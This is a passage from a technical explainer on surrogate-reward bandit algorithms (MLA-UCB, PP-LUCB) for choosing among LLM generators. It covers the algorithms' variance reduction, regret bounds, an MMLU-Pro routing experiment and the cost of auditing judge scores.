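The judge's scores can help even if they give no indication of which generator is best. *Multi-Armed Bandits With Machine Learning-Generated Surrogate Rewards* (Ji, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studies a bandit learner that receives the true reward in every round, along with an easily obtained surrogate for it, such as a model's prediction. The learner also has surrogate scores for each option from before the run. The surrogate may be biased by any amount, in a different direction for each option.

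Their algorithm, MLA-UCB, uses the surrogate to detect luck. If an option has had unusually easy prompts, its surrogate scores during the run will be higher than those in the stock. The algorithm lowers its estimate accordingly:

estimate = average true reward − λ × (average surrogate during the run − average surrogate in the stock).

Suppose 100 answers have an average true reward of 0.80 and an average surrogate score of 0.78, while the average surrogate score in a large stock is 0.75. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 0.785. Adding 0.3 to all of the option's surrogate scores would not change the estimate, because it raises both surrogate averages equally. The algorithm estimates λ from the data, as roughly the slope of a line that predicts the true reward from the surrogate.

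With a large enough stock, this reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the surrogate and the true reward for that option. Ji and colleagues prove that the leading part of the regret is

Σ_k 2Δ_k log T / log( 1 + Δ_k² / (σ_k²(1 − ρ_k²)) ),

where the sum covers the options that are not best, Δ_k is how much worse option k is, and σ_k² is the variance of its true reward. When Δ_k is small compared with σ_k, each term is about 2(1 − ρ_k²)σ_k² log T / Δ_k, so the surrogate reduces regret by the same factor of 1 − ρ_k². The reduction is smaller for larger gaps. With ρ² = 0.5 and Δ_k = σ_k, for example, it is 37% instead of 50%. Ji and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with reliably low regret can improve on this leading term.

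The theorem assumes that the true reward and the surrogate follow a joint normal distribution. Ji and colleagues extend it to other distributions when each decision covers a batch of prompts. The extension requires at least 8(log T)⁴ prompts per batch, where T is the number of decisions. For 1,000 decisions, that is about 18,000 prompts per batch. Their simulations mostly used batches of 100, and the algorithm still reduced regret.

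In one experiment, MLA-UCB chose among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash to answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 academic questions. The true reward was the share of a batch that the chosen model answered correctly. The surrogate was the share that Llama 3.1 70B, a model the operator can run itself, answered correctly on the same batch. The average ρ² was 0.146, and regret fell roughly in proportion, by about 15%, across 1,000 repetitions.

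Llama's result is the same whichever model the learner chooses, so it contains no information about which model is best. It is useful only as a measure of how hard the questions were. A judge that reads the chosen model's answer might correlate more strongly with the true reward, but the study didn't test one.

MLA-UCB's main drawback for a router is that it needs the true reward in every round. At 20 cents per review, a million prompts would cost $200,000. The prompts behind the stock must also resemble the current traffic. If customers start asking harder questions, the algorithm will treat the change as bad luck and raise its estimates too much.

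### Using audits in a router

PP-LUCB and MLA-UCB both search for the option that is best on average, but a router needs the best generator for each prompt. Ji and colleagues leave per-prompt selection to future work. Ao and colleagues suggest estimating quality separately for each class of prompt, which works if there are only a few classes.

We can also give an ordinary contextual bandit the corrected scores instead of the judge's. For a given prompt and generator, the average corrected score is exactly the verified quality, q_k(x). The learner's regret is then quality regret, with no extra term for judge bias, and ε becomes the linear model's error in predicting quality.

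Auditing only some of the answers makes the scores noisier. If a single verified score has a noise variance of 0.01 and the judge typically differs from the reviewer by 0.1, a 10% audit rate raises the variance to about 0.10. The standard deviation rises from 0.1 to about 0.3, so the learner needs roughly ten times as many prompts for the same precision. Over a million prompts, the audits would cost $20,000, on top of $10,000 for the judge. Auditing 1% of answers would cut the cost of the audits to $2,000 but raise the standard deviation to about 1.
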